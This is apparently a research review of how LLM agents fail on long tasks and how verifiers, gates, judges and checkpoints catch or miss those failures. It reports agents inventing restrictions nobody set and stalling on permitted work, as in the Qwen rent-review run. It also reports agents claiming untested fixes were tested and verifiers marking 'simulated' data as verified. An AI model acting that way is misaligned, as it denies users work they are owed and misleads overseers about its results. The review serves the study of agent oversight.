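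Zhao and colleagues found errors in 71% of successful runs, whereas Rahman and colleagues marked a mistake in only 23% of solved command-line runs. Most of this gap must come from how they define an error. Zhao and colleagues count any problematic step, including a slip that the agent soon corrects, while Rahman and colleagues count only steps that lead away from a solution. Anyone quoting a recovery rate for agents should say which kind of error it refers to.

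Many of these errors were much easier to see afterwards than they would have been at the time. Zhao and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the beginnings of 600 runs and judge whether each was already past recovery. It was right about 82% of the runs it flagged, but it flagged only 18.2% of the lost runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before they were past recovery.

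### Failures of personal assistants

*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a different kind of work. The benchmark simulates 60 days in eight people's lives, with 24 problems in each life. For example, an insurer lists a premium as unpaid although the bank has a receipt for it. The agent has to discover the problems itself from records and daily events, get permission where necessary and act before a deadline. Six systems completed between 23.6% and 61.6% of these tasks, and GPT-6 Astra completed the most.

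Models proposed a main cause for each of 1,936 failures, and people checked every one against the record of the run:

| Main obstacle | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Facts not found, combined or remembered | 30.2% |
| Available action not taken, or not adjusted when it failed | 21.3% |
| Restriction that the agent invented | 18.9% |
| Wrong or outdated view of the situation | 6.4% |
| Action carried out incorrectly | 2.0% |
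| Not enough evidence to tell | 21.3% |

The invented restrictions are the most unusual finding. In one run, the system rejected Qwen's request for a rent review because the evidence didn't match the procedure. Nobody had asked for a second record, but Qwen guessed that one was missing, saved a note to try again when it arrived, and was still waiting for it five days later.

Agents lacked some of the missing facts because the test let them inspect only 46 of about 70 records in each simulated life. Zhang and colleagues examined 80 failures and found 35 where the agent lacked a necessary fact at the deadline. In 15 of these, the agent could have obtained the fact despite the limit by using a tool that compares two records. In 49.5% of all failures, the agent had found all the main facts in time.

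The causes varied greatly between models. Grok failed to take or adjust an available action in 47.7% of its failures, compared with 10.1% for Claude Fable 5.1, which more often lacked information. Invented restrictions accounted for 29.8% of Qwen's failures and 2.4% of Astra's, though Astra ran in a different harness, which may explain part of the difference. A safeguard designed around the way one model fails may therefore do little for another.

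Zhang and colleagues also tested some of these explanations by changing what the agent was given. In two of three saved situations, giving Gemini the missing facts raised its success from none of three attempts to all three. Reminders to follow up, retry or try another permitted approach worked less well in two other situations, where they got the agent to act in two of six attempts and to finish in time in only one.

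The clearest result involved a Qwen model with a note that falsely barred it from contacting anyone. The model made the permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 attempts with the false note and in all 60 after Zhang and colleagues corrected it. This is strong evidence that a false restriction in an agent's notes can stop it from acting. The experiment measured only whether the model made the inquiry, not whether it completed the task, and it does not show how often agents write such notes themselves.

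We can't conclude that newer models fail for new reasons, because Zhang and colleagues label the obstacle that still blocked the task, which may not be the first mistake. Their tasks also penalize waiting in a way that most coding tasks don't.

### Causes that recur

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks. It groups more than sixty named kinds of failure into six categories: faulty tool calls, poor planning under several constraints, declining performance over long tasks, breakdowns between cooperating agents, unsafe behaviour, and errors in the benchmarks themselves.

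Two causes in the review, poor planning and guessing at missing information, also appear in the newer studies. On a travel-planning benchmark, only 0.6% of GPT-4's itineraries met every requirement, although they met individual requirements far more often. When a user's request left out a necessary detail, models tended to invent a plausible value instead of asking. The false assumptions in command-line runs and the rent review's imaginary missing record are much the same error.

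Whether planning errors or false assumptions look more important depends on the labelling scheme. In HORIZON, the judge put most failures under planning and hardly any under false assumptions. If an agent wrongly assumes a program is installed and builds its plan around it, the failure could go in either category. People also find this kind of decision hard. In *ATBench* (2026), three annotators matched the final labels 84.7% of the time on the source of a risk and on the harm it could do, but only 67.3% of the time on how the agent had failed.

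Albayaydh and Flechais's review is narrative, so it shows which failures different teams have described, not how common each one is. The three reviewers did not reproduce any of the experiments, and they accept that another team might have grouped the failures differently. They find it somewhat reassuring that several papers arrived at similar categories separately. That is reasonable, though researchers in the same field are also likely to borrow categories from one another.

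### Does the marked step cause the failure?

A person who reads a failed run can say which step looks wrong, but it takes an experiment to tell whether the run would otherwise have succeeded. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restored the agent's situation after various steps of a failed run, let it continue many times from each, and counted how often it succeeded. If, for example, it succeeds in 60% of continuations from just before step 9 and 10% from just after, step 9 removed most of its chance of success.

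They did this for 47 failed runs of one coding agent, using an average of 331 continuations per run. They then compared the results with the first mistakes that four models had marked under Rahman's rules. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers matched the most damaging step. The two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also marked a "mistake" in eight of ten successful runs.

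A human annotator was much less likely to flag successful runs but not clearly better at finding the steps that did the damage. Shen and colleagues tested 10 of the steps this person marked, and 5 brought no drop. With one person and so few steps, we can infer little about the trained pairs of annotators in the larger studies. But the result is consistent with the software runs that Rahman and colleagues collected, where agents did nearly as well with a marked mistake as without one.

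A wrong step may not lower the measured chance of success, either because the agent usually repairs that kind of error or because it makes the error almost every time, so its chances were already poor before the step. In the second case, preventing the error could still help a great deal. *ReplayRCA* (2026) avoids part of this problem by crediting a diagnosis only if acting on it changes the result, but a repair can succeed at a different step from the one where the trouble began.

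Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting a failed run at the point their measurements indicated would raise the success rate from 44% to 57%, and real restarts confirmed the advantage. Restarting at a step that one of the models had marked lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points.

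## What failed runs show about missing checks

If an agent failed for lack of oversight, then the run would have ended differently if something other than the agent had checked its work. The record of a run can support only part of this claim, because it shows whether a check took place, what the check covered and what the agent did next, but not how the run would have gone with a different check.

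"Missing oversight" also covers three different situations. In the first, no check existed, as in the run with the renamed account, where nothing checked the agent's decision to edit the directory before it made the edit. In the second, a check existed but did not cover the relevant evidence, as when a reviewer confirms that a program compiles but nobody runs it. In the third, a check found the problem but nobody fixed it. Adding a check may help in the first situation, but in the third, an agent that ignored the earlier warning may well ignore the new one too.

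### Verification failures in teams of agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied systems in which several language models take roles such as programmer, reviewer and manager and message each other. Six experts analyzed 150 runs and listed 14 kinds of failure, a list known as MAST. Three annotators tried the list on 15 of the runs and agreed closely (kappa 0.88). A language model then applied it to 1,642 runs from seven systems.

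Three of the 14 kinds of failure concern verification, and together they made up 23.5% of all failures: incorrect verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), and stopping before the task was finished (6.2%). In one example of incorrect verification, a simulated software firm called ChatDev wrote a chess program. Its reviewer checked that the code compiled but did not run it or compare it with the rules of chess.

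Better checks could prevent more or less than 23.5% of failures. They might also catch many of the other mistakes, such as repeating the same step (15.7%). But Cemri and colleagues found that flawed verification was common in successful runs too, so its presence in a failed run doesn't show that it caused the failure. MAST also has no category for a correct warning that leads to no repair. The closest is ignoring another agent's input (1.9%).

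Cemri and colleagues tried to fix each of two systems in two ways, by rewriting the agents' instructions and by reorganising how the agents worked together. In the reorganised ChatDev, a run could end only when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the reviews were satisfied.

| System | Original | New instructions | New organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, writing programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
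| AG2, solving mathematics problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |

The gain from reorganising AG2 was not statistically significant. ChatDev improved more, but its scores match 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32, so the difference may be only a few programs. The remedies also changed more than the checking, so it is hard to say how much the checks contributed. The best version of ChatDev still failed on 59% of its programs.

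### Coding agents without an outside check

Newer agents have the same trouble when nobody checks their work. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents on 73 tasks, each of which extends one software feature over 2 to 10 stages. In one task, the agent first adds a command that starts a job, then a command that starts a job and waits for it, and then support for files. Hidden tests graded every stage, but the agents never saw the results and had to build on whatever they had written. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages but completed 49.3% of the features.

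After a stage that passed, the new behaviour agents added in the next stage passed its tests 70.2% of the time, compared with 22.6% after a failed stage. Some of this gap arises because hard tasks cause failures at both stages, but a similar gap remained when Wang, Wu and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task (72.6% against 29.0%). That comparison still mixes strong and weak agents, so it doesn't measure how much a check between stages would help. More direct evidence comes from the records, where 72.9% of failed later stages involved a defect from an earlier one. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

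A check between stages could therefore have found many errors. It would not have been enough on its own, though, because in 36.2% of runs the agent failed the first stage and never recovered. Even if warned at that point that its code was wrong, the agent would still have had to write better code.

The agents ended 73.8% of stages with a passing test of their own, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. Covering more of the requirements helped only a little. Even when the agent's checks covered every requirement, 45% of stages failed, because a test can check the right function against the wrong answer. In a sample of 60 such failures that did not follow an earlier failed stage, the agent always had enough information to work out the correct behaviour. The specifications stated it explicitly in 34 cases, and it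 followed from the specifications or the existing code in the other 26.

### Evidence that agents left unused

Wang and colleagues, who traced the renamed-account run, describe in the most detail what checks could have detected. They used records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 come from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at questions that mostly require web research, and seven come from MAST's collection.

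Claude, a language model, read each run in full and completed a form with 38 fields. It had to find the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, then record what evidence contradicted the fault, whether anything had flagged it, and which kinds of control could have caught it.

The faults usually occurred early. In the Who&When runs, the median fault came 18% of the way through, and a median of 5.5 steps passed between the fault and the visible failure. In 42% of all 95 runs, the agent made a wrong decision although it had adequate information. In 26%, it made something up. For example, one agent gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success. In another 11%, the agent misread or forgot what it had observed.

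Who&When also has human labels for the step that decided each failure. Claude chose the same step in 40 of 88 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the annotators marked the step whose correction would have saved the run, while Claude looked for the first fault that led to the failure. In the coding runs that Shen and colleagues tested, the most damaging step came at a median of 28% of the way through the run.

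In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 32 of these runs, the evidence was already there when the error first occurred. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), they did not act on it. In 41 of those 60, the evidence was in an agent's context but no agent mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

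This figure covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. If an agent uses the evidence, corrects itself and succeeds, its run is left out of the collection. Some agents corrected themselves even in the failed runs. In most of the 11 runs where Claude chose a later step than the human annotators, the agent had repaired the error that the humans marked and then failed because of a different one.

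### Checks that look at the wrong thing

In one run from MAST's collection, an agent tested a fix without finding out whether it worked. The run used HyperAgent, a system with separate agents for planning, editing and running code, to work on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib that made a slider block other controls. The agent responsible for running code wrote a test, but the test opened a window that someone had to operate by hand, and its only output was a message about fonts. The agent still reported that the problem "has been resolved", adding at the end that its output was "just an example". The planning agent then declared the solution tested and ended the task.

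Wang and colleagues suggest requiring every claim to have tested something to cite a record of the test, and requiring the planning agent to read that record itself. A second reviewer who read only the report would probably have made the same mistake as the planner.

The same weakness limits combinations of checks. The chance that two checks both miss a fault is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

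If two checks each miss 30% of faults and their misses are independent, both will miss 9% of faults. If the second check relies on the same misleading report as the first and misses all the same faults, both will still miss 30%.

More information does not help a verifier that does not compare it with anything. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) reports tests of model verifiers on faulty runs and matching sound ones. When the fault was a mismatch between the agent's claims and the final state of the records, two verifiers that had the full history of each run scored −0.27 and −0.94. A negative score means a verifier flagged sound runs more often than faulty ones. A third verifier, which compared the agent's actions with the final state, scored 0.90. When the fault was an action that silently changed nothing, the first two scored −0.10 and −0.20, and the third scored 1.00.

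The check a verifier needs to make depends on where the fault began. Claude applied MAST's label for incorrect verification to 44 of the 95 runs. The fault began with a wrong decision in 16 of these, an invented fact in 16, a garbled or different task passed from one agent to the others in 6, a misread observation in 4, and defective original instructions in 2. To catch an invented fact, the verifier has to check its source. But if a manager has given its team the wrong question, a well-sourced answer can still be useless, so the verifier has to compare the answer with the user's original request.

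### Warnings without repairs

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs (31%). The flag came from the agent at fault or the agent directing it in 17 runs, from a tool or verifier in 9, and from another agent in 3. In 14 more runs, an agent only expressed doubt, with a remark such as "please verify", and there was no follow-up.

The systems responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the fault, and none removed all of it. In Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, the directing agent keeps a progress log and often noticed when the team was repeating the same steps. Its new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

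The absence of successful repairs doesn't show that agents can't repair their errors, because choosing only failed runs, and then the fault that led to each failure, almost guarantees that no response will have fully worked. Wang, Wu and colleagues also included successful runs, and found that agents repaired an earlier error in 34 of the 50 stages where they noticed one. Coding agents in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) repaired a third to a half of their failures when they learned only that verification had failed.

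Agents also have reason to doubt some warnings. In 367 stages of *FeatureArc*, the agent's own last test failed. The agent dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present in 321 of these stages, but checked by running the test on the original code in only 23 of the 321. That is careless, but the explanation may often have been right, since 45.2% of all stages that ended on a failing self-test passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour.

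Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show why repair matters on long tasks. In their example, a sound run has a 3% chance of acquiring a fault at each step, and a run with a fault has a 5% chance of failing for good at each step. Without repair, about 10% of runs last 100 steps without failing for good. If a run with a fault also has a 25% chance of being repaired at each step, about 60% do. Halving the rate of new faults without adding repair would raise the share from 10% to only about 30%. Detecting a fault makes no difference in this model unless it leads to a repair. The numbers are illustrative, not measured, and the model treats every fault as equally easy to repair.

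### Which controls could have reached the failures

For each run, Claude listed every kind of control that would have detected the fault and could have acted on the affected part of the system, then named the most direct one. The lists average nearly four controls per run, so one run can count toward the shares of several controls.

| Control | What it does | Could have reached the fault | Most direct control |
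|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Reads evidence that the agent did not use | 74% | 11 runs |
| Task contract | Fixes the goal, limits and standard of success before work starts | 67% | 17 runs |
| Rechecking the environment | Compares a belief with the actual files, pages or records | 43% | 17 runs |
| Stall rule | Stops a run, or calls for help, when it makes no progress | 40% | 14 runs |
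| Source tracking | Keeps the source of each stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | Lets a person veto or take over | 33% | 0 runs |
| Runtime policy | Blocks forbidden actions | 32% | 3 runs |
| Tests | Compare the result with a set requirement | 21% | 8 runs |
| Coordination rules | Govern how agents share and hand over work | 19% | 4 runs |
| Separating data from instructions | Stops retrieved text from triggering actions | 4% | 1 run |
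| Restore point | Returns the agent to a saved state | 1% | 0 runs |

The 74% for an independent judge follows closely from the earlier finding about unused evidence. If a judge is defined as something that reads what the agent overlooked, it will "reach" nearly every run in which the agent overlooked something. A real judge would have to find that evidence in a long record during the run, without knowing the run would fail. The model judge that Zhao and colleagues tried on command-line runs seldom did this in time.

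The figure for human review is even more speculative, because no people took part in any of the runs. It assumes a reviewer with enough time, attention and authority to act on the record. The figure for runtime policies may be low partly because of the tasks chosen. In 92 runs, the agents never changed a shared or outside system, so there were few dangerous actions to block. Such policies could matter much more for an agent that pays invoices.

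Restore points appear only once in the table, although Claude judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. This is presumably because a saved state can't detect a fault, so something else must first trigger the restore. In another 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and Claude judged that a restored agent would repeat it. In the remaining four, the fault had spread to information shared between agents, which restoring one agent would not fix.

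Nobody has checked Claude's records against independent human annotation of the same fields. The comparison with Who&When's labels covers only where the fault began, not which controls could have caught it. Claude rated its own confidence as medium or low in 57 of the 95 runs. Because every run in the sample failed, the table can't show how often each control would have interrupted a run that was going well.

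### Judgements and trials

"Would have reached the fault" is a judgement about a finished run. Wang and colleagues did not test the control by putting it in place, running the agents again and comparing the results. Two other teams changed failed runs and let them continue, using tasks that partly overlap with those used for the table.

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Magentic-One on the 57 questions from the hand-written part of Who&When and collected new failures. For each attempt within a run, a model diagnosed the error, rewrote the plan or an instruction at that point, and let the system continue from there three times. About 17.6% of these continuations succeeded.

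Ma and colleagues counted a diagnosis as confirmed if at least two of the three continuations succeeded. Of 171 diagnoses, 27 met that standard and 8 led to partial progress. Another 31 were refuted because the agents followed the new instruction and got little or no further. The other 105 were inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the instruction. In one run, the new instruction was to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the browsing agent had no command for that and scrolled down one screen. In three of the inconclusive cases, the advice was correct but the agents lacked the tools to follow it. Those cases became solvable after the researchers added the missing command and improved the handling of PDFs.

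Their trials also suggest that not every failure has one decisive step. Different changes could make the same failed run succeed. They also found the human label uncertain in 14 of the 29 Who&When cases from the GAIA benchmark.

A rerun can also succeed by luck. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), Luan, Yu and colleagues studied 536 failures by three multi-agent systems on web tasks. When they restarted a task from the beginning without changing anything, the same failure came back only 68% of the time. An engineer who adds a check and sees the failure disappear might therefore credit the check when the cause was the model's variability.

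To reduce this problem, Luan and colleagues replayed the recorded run unchanged up to a suspicious step and gave the system specific guidance there. For instance, if the agent had been repeating itself, the guidance included a list of what it had already done and a request for an action that would make progress. One such intervention repaired 20.15% of the failures, whereas restarting the whole task up to three times repaired at most 6.90%, even when a critic or the system itself first reviewed the failed answer.

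These success rates are not direct estimates of what the controls in the table would achieve, because both teams used particular models and kinds of advice. A stronger agent or a better check might do more. Still, the gap between 74% and 20% is a good reason not to treat the table as a forecast. Studies of failed runs show where a check could have acted, but they don't show that adding one would have worked. In 34 of the 95 runs, catching the first fault might not have been enough, because a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure. In a few of those runs, the second fault was a crash of the surrounding software.

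## Tests of automatic checkpoints

In 2026, several teams ran the same agent on the same tasks with and without a check, and most found that the agent succeeded more often with it. But few of them changed only the check, so it is often hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the check itself.

### Gates on airline bookings

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports the cleanest of these experiments. It uses the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*. In these tasks, an agent serves customers under a written policy that the airline's tools do not enforce. If the policy forbids cancelling a ticket and the agent calls the cancellation tool anyway, the tool cancels the ticket and returns no error. In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported a problem.

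Their remedy was a set of gates, each of which encodes one rule of the policy as a short program:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

Before a tool call that would change a record, a gate reads the record and checks the call against its rule. The cancellation gate, for example, checks the fare, the time of booking, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. The other three gates cover baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent has not yet read. If a gate rejects the call, the tool does not run, and the agent receives the reason and can try something else. A gate uses no language model, changes no records, and reads only records that the agent could read.

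GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model from OpenAI, attempted each of the 50 tasks five times. It succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) without the gates and in 105 (42.0%) with them. This gain of 12.4 percentage points has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 4.0 to 21.2, but a repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, 12.3 points. The agent also became more consistent with the gates, as the share of tasks it solved in all five runs (pass^5) rose from 8% to 26%.

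If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear mainly on tasks where they rejected something. They did so on 26 tasks, where success rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose by 5.0 points, from 46.7% to 51.7%. Weighting each gain by its share of the tasks gives the overall result:

26/50 × 19.2 + 24/50 × 5.0 ≈ 12.4

About 10 of the 12.4 points therefore came from tasks where a gate intervened. The other 2.4 points were presumably due to chance, since the gates did nothing on those tasks, and chance may also have affected the first 10.

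The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. It attempted forbidden changes less often, and the gates intervened in 43 of its 250 runs, compared with 83 for GPT-4o-mini. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 66.7% on the 18 tasks where the gates intervened and fell slightly on the rest. This result is much less certain than the first, because the confidence interval for the improvement extends down to 0.4 points and nobody has repeated the experiment.

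The agent's instructions contained the full policy in both conditions, so the experiment compares a written rule with the same rule plus enforcement. Enforcement clearly improved the results. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether a more forceful reminder of the rules would have worked as well. A reminder probably would not have helped when a customer lied, because the agent already knew the rule and applied it to false information. Some of the gain may also have come from the explanation given with each rejection rather than from the rejection itself.

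### One good gate and several doubtful ones

Reddy and colleagues also checked each gate individually, including a fifth gate for basic economy fares that they left out of the main set. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's own solution to the task does not include the blocked call. The last column gives the change in the success rate when they removed one gate from the set of five.

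| Gate | Calls blocked | Blocked correctly | Precision | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The baggage gate blocked 40 legitimate calls and only 2 forbidden ones. A fixed rule is predictable, but an incorrect one makes the same mistake every time.

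Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement. It was responsible for half of all blocks, never blocked wrongly, and was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. But removing it lowered the rate by only 2 points, far less than the 12 points gained with all the gates together. A single task could account for that drop, since each of the 50 tasks is worth 2 points. In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled it correctly in all 16 runs with gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them.

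The other gates may have prevented some of the same failures, which would hide the cancellation gate's full effect. Noise is another possibility. In the table, dropping any of the other four gates improved the results, yet a set of six gates scored 46.0%, more than the main set of four. Differences of a few points in this experiment probably don't mean much. The cancellation gate has the strongest support of the five, but its exact share of the gain is uncertain.

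### Tools that enforce their own rules

Gates did not help where the tools already refused forbidden calls. In the retail part of the same benchmark, a cancellation tool itself checks that an order is still pending. On eight retail tasks, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 of 64 with them. Most of this small loss came from a bug that made a gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted. In a separate test of 200 function-calling tasks, the gate never blocked a call.

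The airline result is less relevant to a company that controls its own booking software, because the company can put the rule into the cancellation tool, which has the same effect as a gate. Gates are more useful when a company connects an agent to software that it can't change.

The gain also depends on how often agents break rules on the tasks. On eight airline tasks chosen because such violations were common, success rose by 30.0 points instead of 12.4. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark on which to repeat the experiment and found none suitable. The closest was WorkBench, a simulated office with permissive tools, but agents seldom broke rules on its tasks. The positive evidence therefore comes from one airline, and the gates have not been tested on any tasks beyond the 50 that Reddy and colleagues used.

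### Checking commands and edits before they run

A gate can also check whether an action will work as written, which needs no information about company policy. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) built such checks for two common actions of coding agents, running a command and editing a file.

The command check tests whether a command is grammatical, whether the program exists on the computer, and whether the program's help text lists the command's options. Althoubi tried it on 9,930 prepared commands, a fifth of them valid. The first two tests alone caught half of the invalid commands and flagged no valid ones. With the third, the check caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, always because it had failed to extract a real option from the help text. Ignoring one ambiguous type of option reduced the false alarms to 7.0% without missing any more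 errors, but the prepared commands included no invalid options of that type.

Catching an invalid command is helpful but seldom essential. If an agent calls a program that doesn't exist, the computer normally returns an error message that the agent can act on. Edits are more dangerous because they can go wrong without producing an error. For example, an agent may read a file and decide to replace lines 20 to 25, but if another change adds a line near the top before the edit takes effect, the edit overwrites the wrong lines. In Althoubi's tests, when the file shifted by one line, 99.1% of such edits corrupted it without producing an error.

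Edits that quote the code they are meant to replace are much safer, because the software can search for the quoted text. Althoubi's guard applies an edit only if it finds one clear match, and otherwise rejects it and prompts the agent to try again. The guard made one silent wrong edit in 8,320 trials. A looser method, which accepts the most similar passage, misplaced 2.3% of single edits to files that had changed and 39% of edits with several parts.

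Because the guard was cautious, it applied only 51% of the single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for the looser method. An agent would have to redo the rest, and Althoubi did not measure whether it would then complete more tasks. The tests also do not measure how often agents make these errors, because Althoubi constructed the bad commands and shifted the files deliberately. The study's only real model output, 42 commands and 9 edits by a Claude model, contained no errors.

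### Checking answers and plans

The checks described so far each test a single action. Others test the results of a task or of its parts. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, added such checks to a small Llama model that answered questions by searching a set of paragraphs. Each question required four linked facts. To answer one, the model had to identify the son of the navigator who had explored the east coast of the continent where a certain man was born. The checks tested, for example, whether there was an answer, whether it was the right kind (a person, if the question began with "who"), and whether a tool had failed.

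Neither the plain agent nor a version that planned first answered any of the questions. All of these runs reached the 12-step limit, and when Afoud and Wu removed the limit, the agents kept calling the same tool until the model provider cut them off. The agent with gates answered eight of ten questions, but these were five questions asked twice. The second round repeated the first exactly, so the result is effectively four out of five.

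Even that difference may have little to do with checking answers. The version with gates also had protections against loops, one of which warned the agent when it repeated an action. Since the plain agent failed by repeating itself, this warning alone might explain the difference. Afoud and Wu acknowledge the problem and plan to test the gates and the loop protections separately.

In the pilot, adding a planner to the agent with gates lowered its score from eight out of ten to one. The plan split each question into subtasks, which left about three steps for each subtask, and one wrong result spoiled everything after it. In the navigator question, the second subtask returned the wrong person, so the third asked for an explorer of that person's east coast. The gates approved the wrong name because it was a real name from a real paragraph, and they checked each part on its own without checking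 whether the parts fitted together.

A model judge asked to approve the plans rejected all five, typically because a plan did not "guarantee" that two things would turn out to be the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will find. Judges were slightly more useful for checking answers. They caught one error that the gates had missed, in which the agent submitted a placeholder instead of an answer. Afoud and Wu then found that three lines of ordinary code could catch the same error. They suggest using a judge while building an agent and adding a gate for any error it repeatedly catches.

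### Verified progress on a computer

*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies checks throughout a much longer task. It keeps a list of requirements, each marked as pending, verified or invalidated. A planner chooses the next subgoal and an actor attempts it, but only a verifier can mark it as done, after looking for evidence in files, web addresses, spreadsheet cells or the screen. In one run, the actor appeared to have exported a picture from a document, but the verifier found no such file and left the requirement pending. The agent tried again, and set the picture as the wallpaper only after the file had appeared on the disk.

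Wu and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. They compared it with the same models working alone and, for two of the models, with three rival harnesses:

| System | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 27.0% | 31.6% | 75.2% |
| VLAA-GUI | 40.2% | 48.2% | |
| OS-Symphony | 43.3% | 52.8% | |
| Agent S3 | 40.8% | 60.2% | |
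| StructAgent | 46.9% | 62.2% | 78.9% |

The gains over the models alone are large, especially for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose success rate nearly doubled. The strongest model, which had the least room to improve, gained only 3.7 points. But harnesses that did not track progress in this way achieved much of the same gain on the Qwen models, with the best coming within 3.6 points of StructAgent on the smaller model and 2.0 points on the larger one. StructAgent also gives the model a planner, a memory built from earlier runs and direct commands for office programs, and none of these comparisons removes only the verifier.

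A separate test measured the verifier on its own, using 354 finished runs. It recognised 81% of the tasks that the agent had completed, while a version that looked only at screenshots recognised 67%. It was less good at recognising failures than successes. The published scores imply that about 28% of the runs it accepted as complete had failed, roughly the same share as for the screenshot version. Wu and colleagues examined 83 of the remaining failures and attributed 30% to the verifier. Its errors included accepting weak evidence and overlooking later actions that had undone earlier work.

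### Subgoals as milestones

A simpler way to track progress is to give the agent a checklist. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 165 web tasks. When the task was to review a to-do list on a code-hosting site, the subgoals were to log in, open the list, read it and open the first item. As it worked, the model looked back over its actions, marked which subgoals it had reached and chose what to do next.

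The success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%, or about 15 more tasks. The share of runs in which the agent got stuck fell from 48.4% to 39.9%, but the share that ended on the wrong page or answer rose from 9.5% to 12.0%.

The model marked its own checklist, so the check does not count as oversight. The gain suggests that a well-organised self-review can help an agent that tends to lose track of its task, but it gives little evidence about whether an independent check would have helped more.

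Wang, Gooding and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Gemma 3, by rewarding it for each subgoal it reached. It then completed 43.0% of the tasks, compared with 35.1% for the same model trained with WebRL, an earlier method. This is a better way to train an agent, but the subgoals are not used to supervise it after training.

### Language models as checkers

Many mistakes in office work are hard to describe with a fixed rule. Detecting them automatically would require a verifier that can interpret the record of a run, which today means another language model.

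Rahman and colleagues, whose labels supplied much of the evidence on first mistakes, tested six leading models on 1,423 of their annotated runs. The best model found the exact step of the first mistake in only 26.8% of the flawed software runs and 32.3% of the flawed command-line runs. When answers within three steps of the mistake counted as correct, the best scores were 48.7% and 54.2%. A live checkpoint that caught a mistake a step or two late might still be useful if the mistake had not yet done any damage.

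Deciding whether a run contained any mistake was easier, but each model leaned heavily toward one answer. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the flawed software runs and 98% of the flawed command-line runs, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 55% of the sound software runs and 80% of the sound command-line runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the sound software runs but missed two-thirds of the flawed ones. A checkpoint based on GPT-5.5 would therefore interrupt most sound command-line runs, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 would miss most flawed software runs. Both models also had the advantage of seeing the whole run, which a live checkpoint would not.

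Rahman and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Scout, on their labels. Scout reads several finished attempts at the same task and selects the one it rates most likely to be correct. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single run to 90.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing from the same attempts, reached 84.3%. Most of Scout's training runs came from Terminal-Bench, possibly including runs of the same tasks, which may have raised its score there. On SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software, Scout raised the success rate only from 75.6% to 78.0%, and one of the agents in the comparison scored 76.8% on its own.

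Selecting a finished run differs from a checkpoint because nothing stops or corrects the agent while it works. Selection is also safe only if the unused runs do no damage. Rahman and colleagues propose that a verifier like Scout could flag mistakes during a run so that the agent can undo them, but they have not tested this. Experiments by Shen and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it would help, since restarting runs at steps that general models had marked as mistakes made the results worse.

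### Written limits and enforced limits

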